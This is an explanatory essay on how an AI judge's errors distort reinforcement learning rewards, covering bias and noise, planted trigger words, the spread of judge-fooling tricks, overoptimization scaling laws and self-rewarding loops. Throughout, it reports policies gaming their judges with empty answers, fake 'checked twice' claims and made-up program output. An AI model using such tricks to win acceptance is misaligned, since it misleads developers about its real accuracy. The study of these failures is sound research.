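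The team estimates that other experienced researchers would agree with these labels 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time at its highest reasoning effort and 48 percent at its lowest. The weakest frontier model agreed about 41 percent of the time. Random guessing on 92 pairs would score between 40 and 60 percent about 95 percent of the time, so only Fable 5 beat chance, and only narrowly. Fable 5 was also the only model that did better with more reasoning both when comparing pairs and when scoring one proposal at a time.

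Some errors arose because many models focused on how well a proposal answered the research question, against the rubric's instructions. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy on pairs written for the same question rose by 17 percentage points, although there were only 18 such pairs.

The human labels are also limited because they record which proposals researchers preferred, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see which ones work. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed with one another only 53 percent of the time, so a model that disagrees with a label is not necessarily wrong. The 77 percent figure applies to pairs that the team selected because one researcher saw a clear difference. For an ordinary batch of proposals, experts may not have a stable verdict for a judge to match.

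An AI judge would still score every proposal in such a batch, and training would act on the score differences even if they had nothing to do with quality.

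## Why can one judge's systematic errors do more harm than many raters' random ones?

An AI judge can be right more often than any single human rater and still be a worse guide for training. Much depends on whether its mistakes cancel out over many answers. A *random error* is unrelated to any feature of the answer once its true quality is accounted for, while a *systematic error* is tied to some feature, such as tone or format.

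### Bias and noise

Suppose an answer's true quality is q and rater i gives it the score

xᵢ = q + b + εᵢ

Here b is the *bias*, an error that every rater makes on answers of this kind. The *noise* εᵢ differs from rater to rater, averages zero and has variance s². Averaging k raters leaves b unchanged, because the average of k copies of b is b. If the raters' noise is independent, the variances add up to ks², and dividing the total score by k divides its variance by k². The averaged noise therefore has variance s²/k, and the averaged score has a mean squared error of

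b² + s²/k

Hiring more raters shrinks the second term towards zero and does nothing to the first.

Suppose one answer deserves 6 out of 10 and another deserves 5, but the worse answer sounds more confident. An AI judge with no noise adds 1.5 points for a confident tone, so it scores the answers 6 and 6.5 and prefers the worse one every time. Human raters in this example ignore the tone, but their scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 3 points. A single rater picks the better answer about 59 percent of the time. Averaging the scores of 25 raters raises this to 88 percent, and averaging 100 raises it to 99 percent.

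Now suppose that every pair is one point apart, that only one pair in twenty has this contrast in tone, and that the judge gets all the others right. The judge is then 95 percent accurate and the single rater 59 percent, so most developers would choose the judge. Researchers who use AI labels as data face a similar problem. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, warn that labelling errors can bias a statistical analysis even when the labels look very accurate.

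Developers rarely pay 100 people to rate one answer, but training averages ratings in a similar way, because each group of answers changes the policy slightly and the changes add up. If 10,000 answers in a run have a confident tone, the human raters' average error on them has a standard deviation of 3/√10,000, or 0.03 points, so the tone adds almost nothing to the average reward. The AI judge adds 1.5 points for the tone every time, so the policy learns to sound confident.

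### Raters who make the same mistakes

The s²/k formula needs raters whose noise is independent. Raters who read the same instructions or share a background may misjudge the same answer in the same direction. Let r be the correlation between any two raters' noise. The variance of the sum then has k terms of s² and k(k − 1) terms of rs², one for each ordered pair of raters. Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average:

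(s²/k) · [1 + (k − 1)r]

Independent raters would reach the same variance with fewer people. Their number is the *effective number* of raters:

k / [1 + (k − 1)r]

With r = 0.25, the 100 raters in the example are equivalent to 3.9 independent ones. If their errors on the two answers are unrelated, they pick the better answer about 68 percent of the time instead of 99. A panel of any size with that correlation is equivalent to at most 1/r = 4 independent raters. If r is 1, as with copies of one judge that always return the same score, the effective number is 1. Different AI judges can also be highly correlated, and Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which nine of them were equivalent to about two independent ones. The formula covers only the noise, so any bias shared by the whole panel is an additional error.

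Some human error really is close to a coin flip. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe annotators who either read a pair of answers carefully or pick one at random to save effort. If an annotator is careful with probability c, and a fraction p of careful people prefer answer A, then A wins with probability

cp + (1 − c)/2

If careless annotators choose at random, A's margin over one half is c(p − ½), where c is how often annotators are careful and p is the share of careful people who prefer A. Carelessness therefore shrinks the preference but keeps its direction. With c = 0.8 and p = 0.7, A wins 66 percent of comparisons. Real people also share biases that this model leaves out. Liu and colleagues suggest monitoring annotators by their self-consistency, which should expose those who choose at random. An AI judge with a fixed bias would pass this check because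 it makes the same mistake each time.

### What random errors do to the learning signal

Many recent experiments use a checker that marks each answer right or wrong, which makes the effect of random errors easy to calculate. Let c(o) be 1 if answer o is right and 0 if it is wrong. The checker accepts a right answer with probability 1 − FNR and a wrong one with probability FPR, where FNR and FPR are its false-negative and false-positive rates. The average reward for answer o is therefore

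FPR + (1 − FPR − FNR) · c(o)

This expression depends on the answer only through whether it is right. A wrong answer sometimes earns a reward by luck, and the update then makes similar answers more likely. But the checker accepts those answers no more often than other wrong ones, so the effect averages out. No wording, format or style raises the acceptance rate, so the policy can raise its reward only by being right more often. With a systematic error, FPR depends on what the answer contains, so the policy can also raise its reward by changing the contents of wrong answers.

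Subtracting the group average removes the constant FPR. What remains is the gap between right and wrong answers, scaled by

J = 1 − FPR − FNR

Statisticians call J *Youden's index*. It is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. The lenient language-model judge tested on MATH-500 had a J of about 0.50. Qwen3-4B, which judged its own arithmetic in Zhou's experiment, had a J of about 0.31.

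Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this means for GRPO, which also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ. In their simplest model the policy gives either a right or a wrong answer to a prompt. If p is the probability of a wrong one and η the learning rate, p changes at the rate

−η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

When J is positive, p falls towards 0, and noise in the checker only slows it down. Rad and colleagues call this "rate, not fate" and estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the training needed. When J is negative, p rises towards 1.

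They tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs, with a checker that erred at random at chosen rates. Before training, the model solved 12.8 percent of validation problems on the first try. After 1,410 steps it solved 20.8 percent with a perfect checker, 18.6 percent at J = 0.7 and 13.4 percent at J = 0. At J = −0.1, with 60 percent false positives and 50 percent false negatives, it solved 0.16 percent. The type of error also mattered. At J = 0.3, the model reached 16.0 percent when all the errors were false negatives and 14.6 percent when they were all false positives. The runs were too short to show whether the models trained with noisy checkers would have caught up.

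Policies trained with a lower J may never catch up if training includes a KL penalty for drifting from the starting model. The reward's effect shrinks as J falls, while the penalty's stays the same. According to Rad and colleagues' analysis, the policy then settles between its starting accuracy and perfect accuracy, closer to the start when J is lower, and longer training would not help.

A developer who knows both error rates can undo the scaling by subtracting FPR from each reward and dividing by J. However, the derivation in *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) shows that this correction also divides the variance from the errors by J², which makes that variance about 11 times larger at J = 0.3.

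### How much random error can training take?

Reinforcement learning can sometimes tolerate a lot of random error in its rewards. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed the rewards for a random share of the questions. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 started at about 5 percent and peaked at 75.9 percent with correct rewards. It still peaked at 72.0 percent with 40 percent of questions reversed, when J (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate) was only 0.2. At 50 percent, where J is 0, training failed.

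The same treatment reduced a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, to 0 percent on MATH-500. The researchers had reversed the grading on 30 percent of the questions, so J was 0.4, and the theory predicts only slower learning at that value. Lv and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama's weaker reasoning before training. Qwen's tolerance may come partly from its earlier training. Gupta and Joshi report that a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from completely random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. That model could also complete 54.6 percent of the test's problems when given the first 60 percent of each, which suggests that its training data included them. Llama-3.1-8B could complete 3.8 percent.

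The effect of errors also depends on how they fall within a group of answers to the same question. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for a whole group together, which turns advantages of +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4 into −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. If a fraction p of groups are reversed, the average advantage is (1 − 2p) times the correct one. They thought that reversing the rewards for single answers would matter even less, but Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that it lowered scores more. They trained Qwen3 8B on short programming problems, where its best average test score with correct rewards was 0.900. Reversing 10 percent of whole groups gave 0.891, and reversing 10 percent of single answers gave 0.864, although the second figure comes from only two runs.

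One likely reason is that when all eight answers in a group are wrong, reversing every grade still gives them all the same score, so the policy learns nothing from the group. Reversing only one grade makes that answer the only one marked correct, with an advantage of about +2.6.

For whole-group reversals, Plesner and colleagues' late scores stayed within about 2 points of the clean run up to a 30 percent rate and dropped substantially at 40 percent. They drew new errors each time a problem came up, which they note does not imitate a checker with lasting blind spots. They also replaced the program that ran the tests with a language model that predicted the results. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. The small judge lowered the score far more than reversing 30 percent of the groups at random did, though each figure comes from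 a single run and the small judge may have made more errors.

### Errors tied to a word

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of systematic errors by planting them in an otherwise perfect checker. They trained two pretrained models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on decimal arithmetic, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Training ran for 500 steps of a variant of GRPO, each with 64 new questions and four answers per question. They then tested every trained model on 500 new questions, with 16 answers per question. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

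| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| No errors | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects answers with a common formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10 percent of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
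| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors mostly slowed learning, though rejecting half of OLMo's correct answers lowered its score by 13.5 points within the 500 steps. The "python" rule left both models far worse than before training, even though very few wrong answers triggered it at the start.

The outputs show why the two words had different effects. Under the "Certainly" rule, the model opened with "Certainly!" and then mostly did the sum properly. Once nearly every answer contained the word, nearly all of them earned the full reward and learning stalled. Under the "python" rule, the model wrote Python-like code and then made up the output. Rewarding the word also reinforced the habit of writing code that came with it, in place of doing the arithmetic.

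Egashira and colleagues measure this with the *conditional advantage* of a trigger, which is the average advantage that a perfect checker would give to the answers containing it. A positive value means answers with the trigger tend to be better than the rest of their group. They trained OLMo3-7B with dozens of checkers, each of which accepted any answer containing a particular three-word trigger phrase. Frequent phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, and phrases with a positive one led to a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative value mostly did no harm, because the policy dropped them as it learned to do the sums.

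Two of the phrases had almost the same conditional advantage. "Let me verify" appeared in 5.9 percent of answers at the start, and the model trained on it ended at 89 percent accuracy. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8 percent, and the model trained on it ended at 2 percent accuracy, repeating its prompt instead of answering. A checker that accepts half of all wrong answers at random starts with a far higher error rate than either of these, but OLMo still reached 87.4 percent accuracy with it.

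The harm also depended on how reliably the rule rewarded the word "python". When the rule passed only 80 percent of the answers containing the word, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. When it passed half of them, the policy did not exploit it, and training went almost as well as with a perfect checker. This may be because a made-up answer that always passes gets a reward of 1, the maximum. If it passes half the time, its average reward is about 0.5, and working out the sums gets a higher average reward once the model gets more than half of them right.

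A trigger is also harmless if the policy never produces it. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been post-trained, never wrote "python" during its run and trained as if the checker were perfect. With the same checker, a pretrained model would have collapsed.

Systematic false negatives did less damage than false positives, because a policy can avoid them and still answer correctly, whereas false positives reward wrong answers. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector. After a delay, both improved at arithmetic.

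Even among false positives, the initial error rate was a poor guide to the final result. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near-misses the checker accepted, so that it accepted only errors on one side of the true value. This lowered the initial false-positive rate but made the final result worse, especially for OLMo, probably because it pushed the model to guess consistently too high or too low.

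Using a perfect checker on one step in ten largely rescued the runs that had stalled. That schedule only slowed the "python" collapse, which the researchers prevented by using the checker on every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work.

The planted rules are cruder than a real judge's errors, and the task is simple, but the pattern held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter model. Lv and colleagues saw something similar with a reward function that did not check answers and gave credit for 40 phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "let me check". Qwen-2.5-7B peaked at 70.2 percent on MATH-500, because the phrases came with useful habits. Its accuracy then fell as it kept reconsidering its answers until it ran out of space to state one.

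Systematic errors that arise naturally can also be hard to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined training on programming problems whose tests let some wrong programs through. Those false positives did not spread during training, and accuracy on separate tests barely fell. But nearly half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on a set of tasks that the researchers could predict. An average over all tasks would have hidden this.

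### How noise becomes a fixed error

Random errors stay random only if each answer gets a new, independent error. In a distilled pipeline, the preference model learns the mistakes in one fixed set of labels and then applies them to every answer in training.

Each answer in preference data also usually appears in only one comparison, so the preference model can't estimate a separate score for each answer and has to predict scores from features of the text. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts this with a public chatbot leaderboard, where 1.7 million comparisons cover 130 models. Each model takes part in more than 26,000 comparisons, which gives random errors many chances to average out.

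As a simplified example of how chance can affect those predictions, suppose a stylistic feature has no bearing on quality and appears in only one of the two answers in 100 of the labelled pairs. If the labels on those pairs are coin flips, the answer with the feature wins at least 60 of them about 2.8 percent of the time. A model fitted to a 60–40 split adds log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points, to the score of any answer with the feature. Among 1,000 such features, about 28 would get a bonus at least that large by chance.

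The labelling mistakes were random, but the bonuses they produced are fixed. The policy's score goes up every time it uses one of those 28 features, so training can find and reinforce them. Real preference models share parameters across features and usually have some protection against overfitting, which shrinks the bonuses without removing them all. More labels also help. With 10,000 pairs per feature, chance would typically move the split by only half a percentage point.

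Collecting more labels from a single AI judge does not remove its bias. The usual loss for preference models comes from the *Bradley–Terry model* of paired comparisons. Sun and colleagues show that this model fits human labels if each annotator's personal bias is an independent random draw. When one judge labels every pair, the same bias enters every label, so the preference model learns q + b, the true quality plus the judge's bias, and extra labels only make its estimate of b more precise.

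Lv and colleagues compared policies trained on preference models of different accuracy, with GPT-4o and three graduate students judging the policies' answers to open-ended questions. The policy trained on an 85 percent accurate model had an advantage in net wins of only 4 points over the one trained on a 75 percent model, but about 25 points over the one trained on a 65 percent model. The weakest model's scores also clustered around the middle, so the researchers could not tell how much of the loss came from its errors and how much from the clustering.

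Fixed errors do less harm when each is confined to a single question and they share no common feature. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced part of an answer key with the wrong answers that the model gave most often. With up to 30 percent of the key wrong, results in most settings stayed close to those with a clean key. Beyond that, they depended on the model and the subject. Qwen models still improved in mathematics and science with 70 percent wrong, while Llama got worse with 50 percent wrong. Llama learned the wrong answers in mathematics almost as fast as the right ones, so its training reward did not reveal the problem.

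## How do a judge's errors compound during training?

A judge's systematic error grows through repetition. When the policy happens to write an answer that the judge overrates, the answer scores above its group's average, and the update makes similar answers a little more likely. The next batch then contains more of them and pushes the policy harder in the same direction.

### How a rare trick takes over

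Suppose a policy gets 20 percent of its ordinary answers to some hard questions right. The judge accepts all the right answers and a quarter of the wrong ones, so it accepts 40 percent of ordinary answers. One answer in 100 uses a trick, such as claiming at the end to have checked the result twice. The trick answers are all wrong, but the judge accepts 90 percent of them.

An accepted answer earns 1 and a rejected one 0. If p is the share of trick answers, the average reward is 0.4 + 0.5p. Gradient ascent moves the trick's log-odds, L = log(p/(1 − p)), in proportion to the effect on that average:

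change in L per update = η · Δ · p(1 − p)

Here Δ is the trick's score advantage, 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, and η is the step size. The factor p appears because training can only reward trick answers that the policy writes. The factor (1 − p) appears because, as the trick spreads, it raises the average score that each answer is compared with. Setting η to 20 keeps the example short.

If the first batch has 1,000 answers, ten use the trick and the judge accepts nine of them. Those ten answers earn an average reward of 0.9, compared with 0.405 for the whole batch, so the update raises the trick's share of answers from 1.0 to 1.1 percent. The table shows the later updates, with all figures in percent.

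| Updates so far | Answers using the trick | Answers the judge accepts | Answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 40.5 | 19.8 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 40.8 | 19.7 |
| 8 | 3.5 | 41.8 | 19.3 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 43.8 | 18.5 |
| 11 | 14.0 | 47.0 | 17.2 |
| 12 | 35.3 | 57.6 | 12.9 |
| 13 | 84.2 | 82.1 | 3.2 |

Almost nothing changes for eight updates, but five updates later the trick dominates. GRPO limits the size of each update, which would spread the last jumps over more steps.

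How quickly the trick spreads depends on its starting rate and its score advantage, because early in training each update changes L by roughly ηΔp. If the trick starts at 0.5 percent instead of 1 percent, it appears in more than half of all answers by update 23 instead of update 13. If it starts at 1 percent but its score advantage is 0.25, it passes half at update 24.

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems against seven AI judges. They studied 14 kinds of empty answer, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:". They defined each pattern's *exposure* as how often the starting policy wrote it multiplied by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 of the main runs where the policy exploited the judge, the first pattern to spread rapidly was the one with the highest exposure, but it was the pattern the judge accepted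 most readily in only six of those runs. The training step at which it began to spread was close to inversely proportional to its exposure.

The researchers had to plant the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on examples of them. Before that, the patterns appeared in only 19 of the policy's 174,760 answers, and three control runs without planting showed no exploitation within 300 steps.

Fixing one flaw may lead training to exploit another. When Lyu and colleagues blocked one pattern with a rule, another took over in all four runs. In six other cases, a second pattern spread after the first, and each time the judge accepted the second more often. Once most responses in a group use the first pattern, the group's average is close to that pattern's acceptance rate, so only a pattern with a higher rate can still gain.

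Lyu and colleagues kept their training recipe fixed. When other parts of the recipe vary, how often a policy exploits loopholes at the start is a weaker guide to when exploitation will take over. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) ran 325 training runs on programming problems with loopholes in the automatic grading. Some policies that exploited the loopholes more often at the start took longer to be dominated by exploitation. Exploitation took over sooner when the policy wrote more answers per prompt or when the prompts were ordered from easy to hard. The timing also varied between repeated runs of the same recipe.

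My example also assumes that the policy can't get better at the questions while the trick spreads. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) analyses the opposite extreme, a policy that can adjust the probability of every answer separately. For such a policy, GRPO with a yes-or-no reward and a drift penalty raises the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor. In my example, the judge accepts 198 right answers, 198 ordinary wrong ones and 9 trick answers out of every 1,000. Accuracy would therefore rise to about 49 percent, and trick answers would make up about 2 percent of the total.

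Real models fall somewhere between the two. Their parameters are shared across questions, so a stock phrase learned on one question carries over to all the others, while the solution to one problem usually doesn't solve the next. Training favors a trick like this when it spreads across questions faster than the ability to solve them.

### The judge's error rate goes out of date

As the policy shifts toward answers that the judge misgrades, the judge marks a larger share of wrong answers as correct. In the example, this false-positive rate rises from 26 percent to 82 percent.

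Zhou measured this drift by freezing the judge and giving it wrong answers from before and after self-training. For Qwen3-4B, the share it accepted rose from 65 to 89 percent. For Qwen3-8B, whose judge had been the strictest of the three sizes tested, it rose from 44 to 93 percent. The number of wrong answers hardly changed, so training had mostly replaced unconvincing mistakes with convincing ones. In a control that rewarded matches with the answer key, accuracy rose by about three points and the gap between the judge's pass rate and true accuracy stayed flat, which suggests that the judge's reward caused the drift.

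The problem is worse in distilled pipelines, because the preference model learned from the starting policy's answers. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that more labels of the same kind can't solve it. No preference model matches the labeller's preferences everywhere, so even with unlimited data it converges on the best approximation for the answers it was trained on. A different approximation is generally best for the answers a later policy writes.

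Their remedy refits the preference model on the old labelled pairs, giving more weight to pairs whose two answers the current policy is more likely to write than the starting policy was. This needs no new labels, and it improved results on summarization and chatbot tasks. It works less well as the policy moves further from its starting point, because the estimate then depends mostly on a few heavily weighted pairs.

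### The acceptance gap

The harm from false positives has a simple formula. Let a be the policy's accuracy, and FPR and FNR the judge's error rates on the policy's current answers. The judge's overall acceptance rate is then

a(1 − FNR) + (1 − a) · FPR

Subtracting a gives the *acceptance gap*, the amount by which the judge overstates the policy's accuracy:

(1 − a) · FPR − a · FNR

In the example, FNR is zero, so the gap starts at 0.802 × 0.258, or about 21 points, and ends at 0.968 × 0.815, or about 79 points. The gap is negative when the judge rejects more right answers than it accepts wrong ones.

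Since FPR can't exceed 1 and FNR can't be less than 0, the gap is never larger than 1 − a. It is at most 10 points for a policy that is right 90 percent of the time and at most 80 points for one that is right 20 percent of the time. Zhou found gaps close to this limit when accuracy was low and much smaller ones when it was high.

The ceiling depends on how hard the task is for the policy. When Qwen3-4B could reason before answering, it got 64 percent of the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark right, and its gap before training was about 9 points. On grade-school problems, with an answer format that suppressed its reasoning, its gap was about 51 points.

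GRPO gives hard tasks a second disadvantage. If the judge accepts a share q of a group, Mroueh shows that each accepted answer has an advantage of

√((1 − q)/q)

When pass/fail rewards are normalized within a group of sampled answers, an accepted answer's advantage is 3 if the judge accepts a tenth of the group and 0.5 if it accepts four-fifths. On hard questions a successful trick is often the only accepted answer in its group, so training reinforces it strongly. Lyu and colleagues compared problems their policy solved about 17 percent of the time with problems it solved about 76 percent of the time. With planted tricks, the policy exploited the judge in 12 of 21 runs on the hard problems and in none of the 12 runs on the easy ones.

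### The first scaling laws

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gave the first quantitative account of how reward and quality diverge. Human labels would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the human labellers. Its score, the *gold reward*, counts as true quality in the experiment. The model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which the researchers used to train smaller preference models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. A smaller model's score is the *proxy reward*.

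They then pushed a policy towards high proxy reward in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling the policy stays the same, writes n answers and returns the one with the highest proxy score. The other method was reinforcement learning. They measured how far each had moved from the starting policy by

d = √KL(π ‖ π₀)

For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for n = 1,000. The gold reward followed these two curves:

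best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R(d) is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy, measured in standard deviations of the gold score. The coefficient α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β how strongly further optimization reduces the gain. (This β is unrelated to the penalty coefficient β in the training objective.) Both are fitted to data separately for each method. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

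Both curves rise, peak and fall. Setting each derivative to zero puts the best-of-n peak at d = α/2β and the reinforcement learning peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). The best-of-n peak is halfway to the point where that curve's gain is gone, and the reinforcement learning peak is about 37 percent of the way to the same point on its own curve. The proxy reward kept rising past the peak, so a developer watching only that number would not know when to stop. Larger preference models had a smaller β and a later peak. A larger policy started out better but peaked at almost the same divergence.

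The falling part of the curve can't come from random error alone. If the proxy is quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, raising proxy reward still raises gold reward on average, but by less. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike any in the preference model's training data. For example, longer answers may have been better in that data, so the model keeps rewarding length even when more of it no longer helps.

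Later work supports the general shape. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train on preference pairs without a separate preference model, although another simple curve fit about as well. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias also considered the amount of preference data. They found that the peak gain grows with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, and that the divergence a developer allows should grow like log M. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only about 40 percent. They tested this by selecting and reweighting answers rather than training a policy.

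These curves show how a preference model diverges from its labeller. In RLAIF the labeller is the AI judge, so the judge's own errors are additional. When the judge provides the reward directly, there is no preference model to diverge from it, but its own errors remain.

### What a drift penalty does and does not prevent

The usual defence is a KL penalty, which keeps the policy's answers similar to those the judge was tested on. It therefore helps most against errors that appear only after the policy has moved far from its starting point.

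At common settings, the KL penalty may do very little. In the worked example, raising the trick's share of answers from 1 to 84 percent produces a KL divergence of about 3.4. With the penalty coefficient β at 0.01, as in the runs of Mahmoud and colleagues, the penalty subtracts only 0.034 from the reward, while the judge's acceptance rate rises by 0.42. The policy with the highest penalized reward raises the trick's log-odds by Δ/β, where Δ is how much using the trick raises an answer's chance of acceptance. Keeping the trick below half of all answers would take a β above 0.11, and keeping it below 2 percent would take about 0.7. A penalty that strong would hold back an equally rare good habit just as much.

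In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked like stopping training early. Penalized and unpenalized runs had the same gold reward when their policies had moved the same distance from where they started. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be sensitive to their training settings.

Distance from the starting policy is also an imperfect measure of risk. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a small change can concentrate the policy on an error close to where it started. A trick that already appears in 10 percent of answers can spread to half of them at a divergence of 0.5, while one that starts at 1 percent needs a divergence of 1.6. The penalty on divergence is therefore weakest against the judge's errors that the starting policy already triggers often.

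### When the trained model becomes the judge

In *self-rewarding* training, the judge changes too, because each version of the model grades the answers used to train the next. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) started with Llama 2 70B, fine-tuned on a few thousand examples of answering and judging. The model wrote four answers to each new prompt and gave each answer three separate scores out of 5. The researchers paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers and trained the next version on these pairs with direct preference optimization. They produced three versions this way.

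The model's judging improved along with its answers. Its agreement with human rankings of pairs rose from 78.7 percent for the first version to 80.4 and then 81.7 percent. But the test used a fixed set of answers from a public dataset, so it doesn't measure how well the third version judged its own answers. The third version's answers were more than twice as long as the first's. The researchers note that length is known to correlate with estimated quality, and leave open whether the loop can lead to reward hacking.

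*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a simplified version of this loop, in which the reward for an answer is the log of the probability the model already gives it. It proves that repeated rounds make the model more stable, and that the influence of a poor starting point shrinks exponentially. But stable here means that the model puts most of its probability on a single answer, whether or not that answer is true.

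When the penalty weight is 1, an ideal update in this setting squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to one. If the model gives a wrong answer 60 percent of the time and the right one 40 percent, the wrong answer's probability rises to 69 percent after one round, 84 percent after two and 96 percent after three. Fu and colleagues also describe 2025 methods that make the rewards more consistent from round to round, but consistency alone would not correct this mistake.

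Gao and colleagues calculated the effect of splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds and training a new preference model on new gold labels before each one. Assuming that α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold reward is higher by βd log k than with a single round. The calculation doesn't apply to a self-rewarding loop, where the new labels come from the model itself instead of an outside source.

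There is still little evidence that flaws pass from one generation to the next. In the longest of Zhou's self-judging experiments, the judge's pass rate rose to about 90 percent and stayed there for five rounds, while accuracy hardly changed. The loop didn't correct itself, but this run doesn't separate changes in the model's judging from changes in its answers. The outcome also depends on chance. With Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, three of five runs with different random seeds developed the problem.

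Lyu and colleagues compared a judge with the model it was fine-tuned from. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9 percent versus 93.3 percent), but it accepted a lone bracket as a correct solution on 63 percent of problems, compared with 13 percent for the original model. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original model in one.

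## How much overoptimization has been measured on tasks with checkable answers?

On tasks with known answers, researchers can train a model on rewards from an AI judge and use the answer key only to count correct answers before and after training. A developer with an answer key would usually build the reward from it, but these experiments show how far a judge's verdicts can drift from the truth, which is much harder to measure on medical advice or research reports.

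### A hidden answer key

In Zhou's main experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 grade-school maths questions and judged them itself. Whenever it accepted one answer to a question and rejected another, the two formed a preference pair, and training made the accepted answer more likely. Each run had two such rounds.

Every question has a whole number as its answer, so a short program could compare the policy's final number with the correct one. The correct number was not in the policy's or the judge's prompt and never affected the reward. Zhou ran this check on 1,319 test questions that the policy had not trained on. If the judge's acceptance rate on those questions rises but the share of correct answers does not, the acceptance rate overstates the policy's progress.

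Averaged over three runs, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 71.6 to 93.8 percent, while true accuracy went from 20.9 to 20.2 percent. A developer who saw only the judge's verdicts would have thought the model had nearly mastered grade-school maths, although about four in five of its answers were wrong. On a smaller set of questions, Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters ended with gaps of 53 to 64 points between acceptance and accuracy. Training the Qwen policy against a Llama judge still left a gap of about 40 points. Acceptance was still inflated when three judges from different developers had to agree, but not when the judge had to commit to its own answer first.

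The control run that rewarded matches with the answer key showed no such inflation, but it gained only about 3 points of accuracy, so this model could learn little in two short rounds even with perfect rewards. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how badly a judge can mislead a developer than of how much a bad judge reduces learning.

### When the gap stayed small

In all of these runs the policy answered without reasoning first. When Qwen3 models could reason, they got 76 to 88 percent of the questions right, and the judge overstated their accuracy by only 9 to 13 points. In the run with 84 percent accuracy, the judge still accepted 54 percent of the wrong answers. Because only 16 percent of the answers were wrong, it overstated accuracy by 8.6 points out of a possible 16. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the model was right 89 percent of the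 time and the judge slightly understated its accuracy.

Results also varied by chance between runs. In three of five Gemma-3-12B runs, acceptance rose from 65 percent to between 81 and 86 percent, while accuracy stayed near 24 percent. In the other two, acceptance fell slightly. A developer who ran the experiment once could easily have got one of those two and concluded that the judge was safe.

Answer length would not have been a dependable warning sign. In the three inflated Gemma runs, the share of answers that hit the length limit rose from 14 percent to at least 40 percent, whereas Qwen's accepted wrong answers became shorter.

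### Picking the best of 16 programs

A judge can also mislead without any training. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B, with reasoning turned on, write 16 programs for each of 120 recent programming problems, and the same model judged them. Hidden unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones, checked whether each program was correct.

With one program per problem, the judge's acceptance rate was 20 points above the true pass rate. When Zhou used the judge to pick one program out of 16, the gap grew to 59 points, while the true pass rate rose only from 27 to 29 percent. By the best-of-n formula that Gao and colleagues used, choosing among 16 answers shifts a policy by a KL divergence of at most 1.8. That small shift is enough to widen the gap when the pool already contains wrong programs that the judge rates highly.

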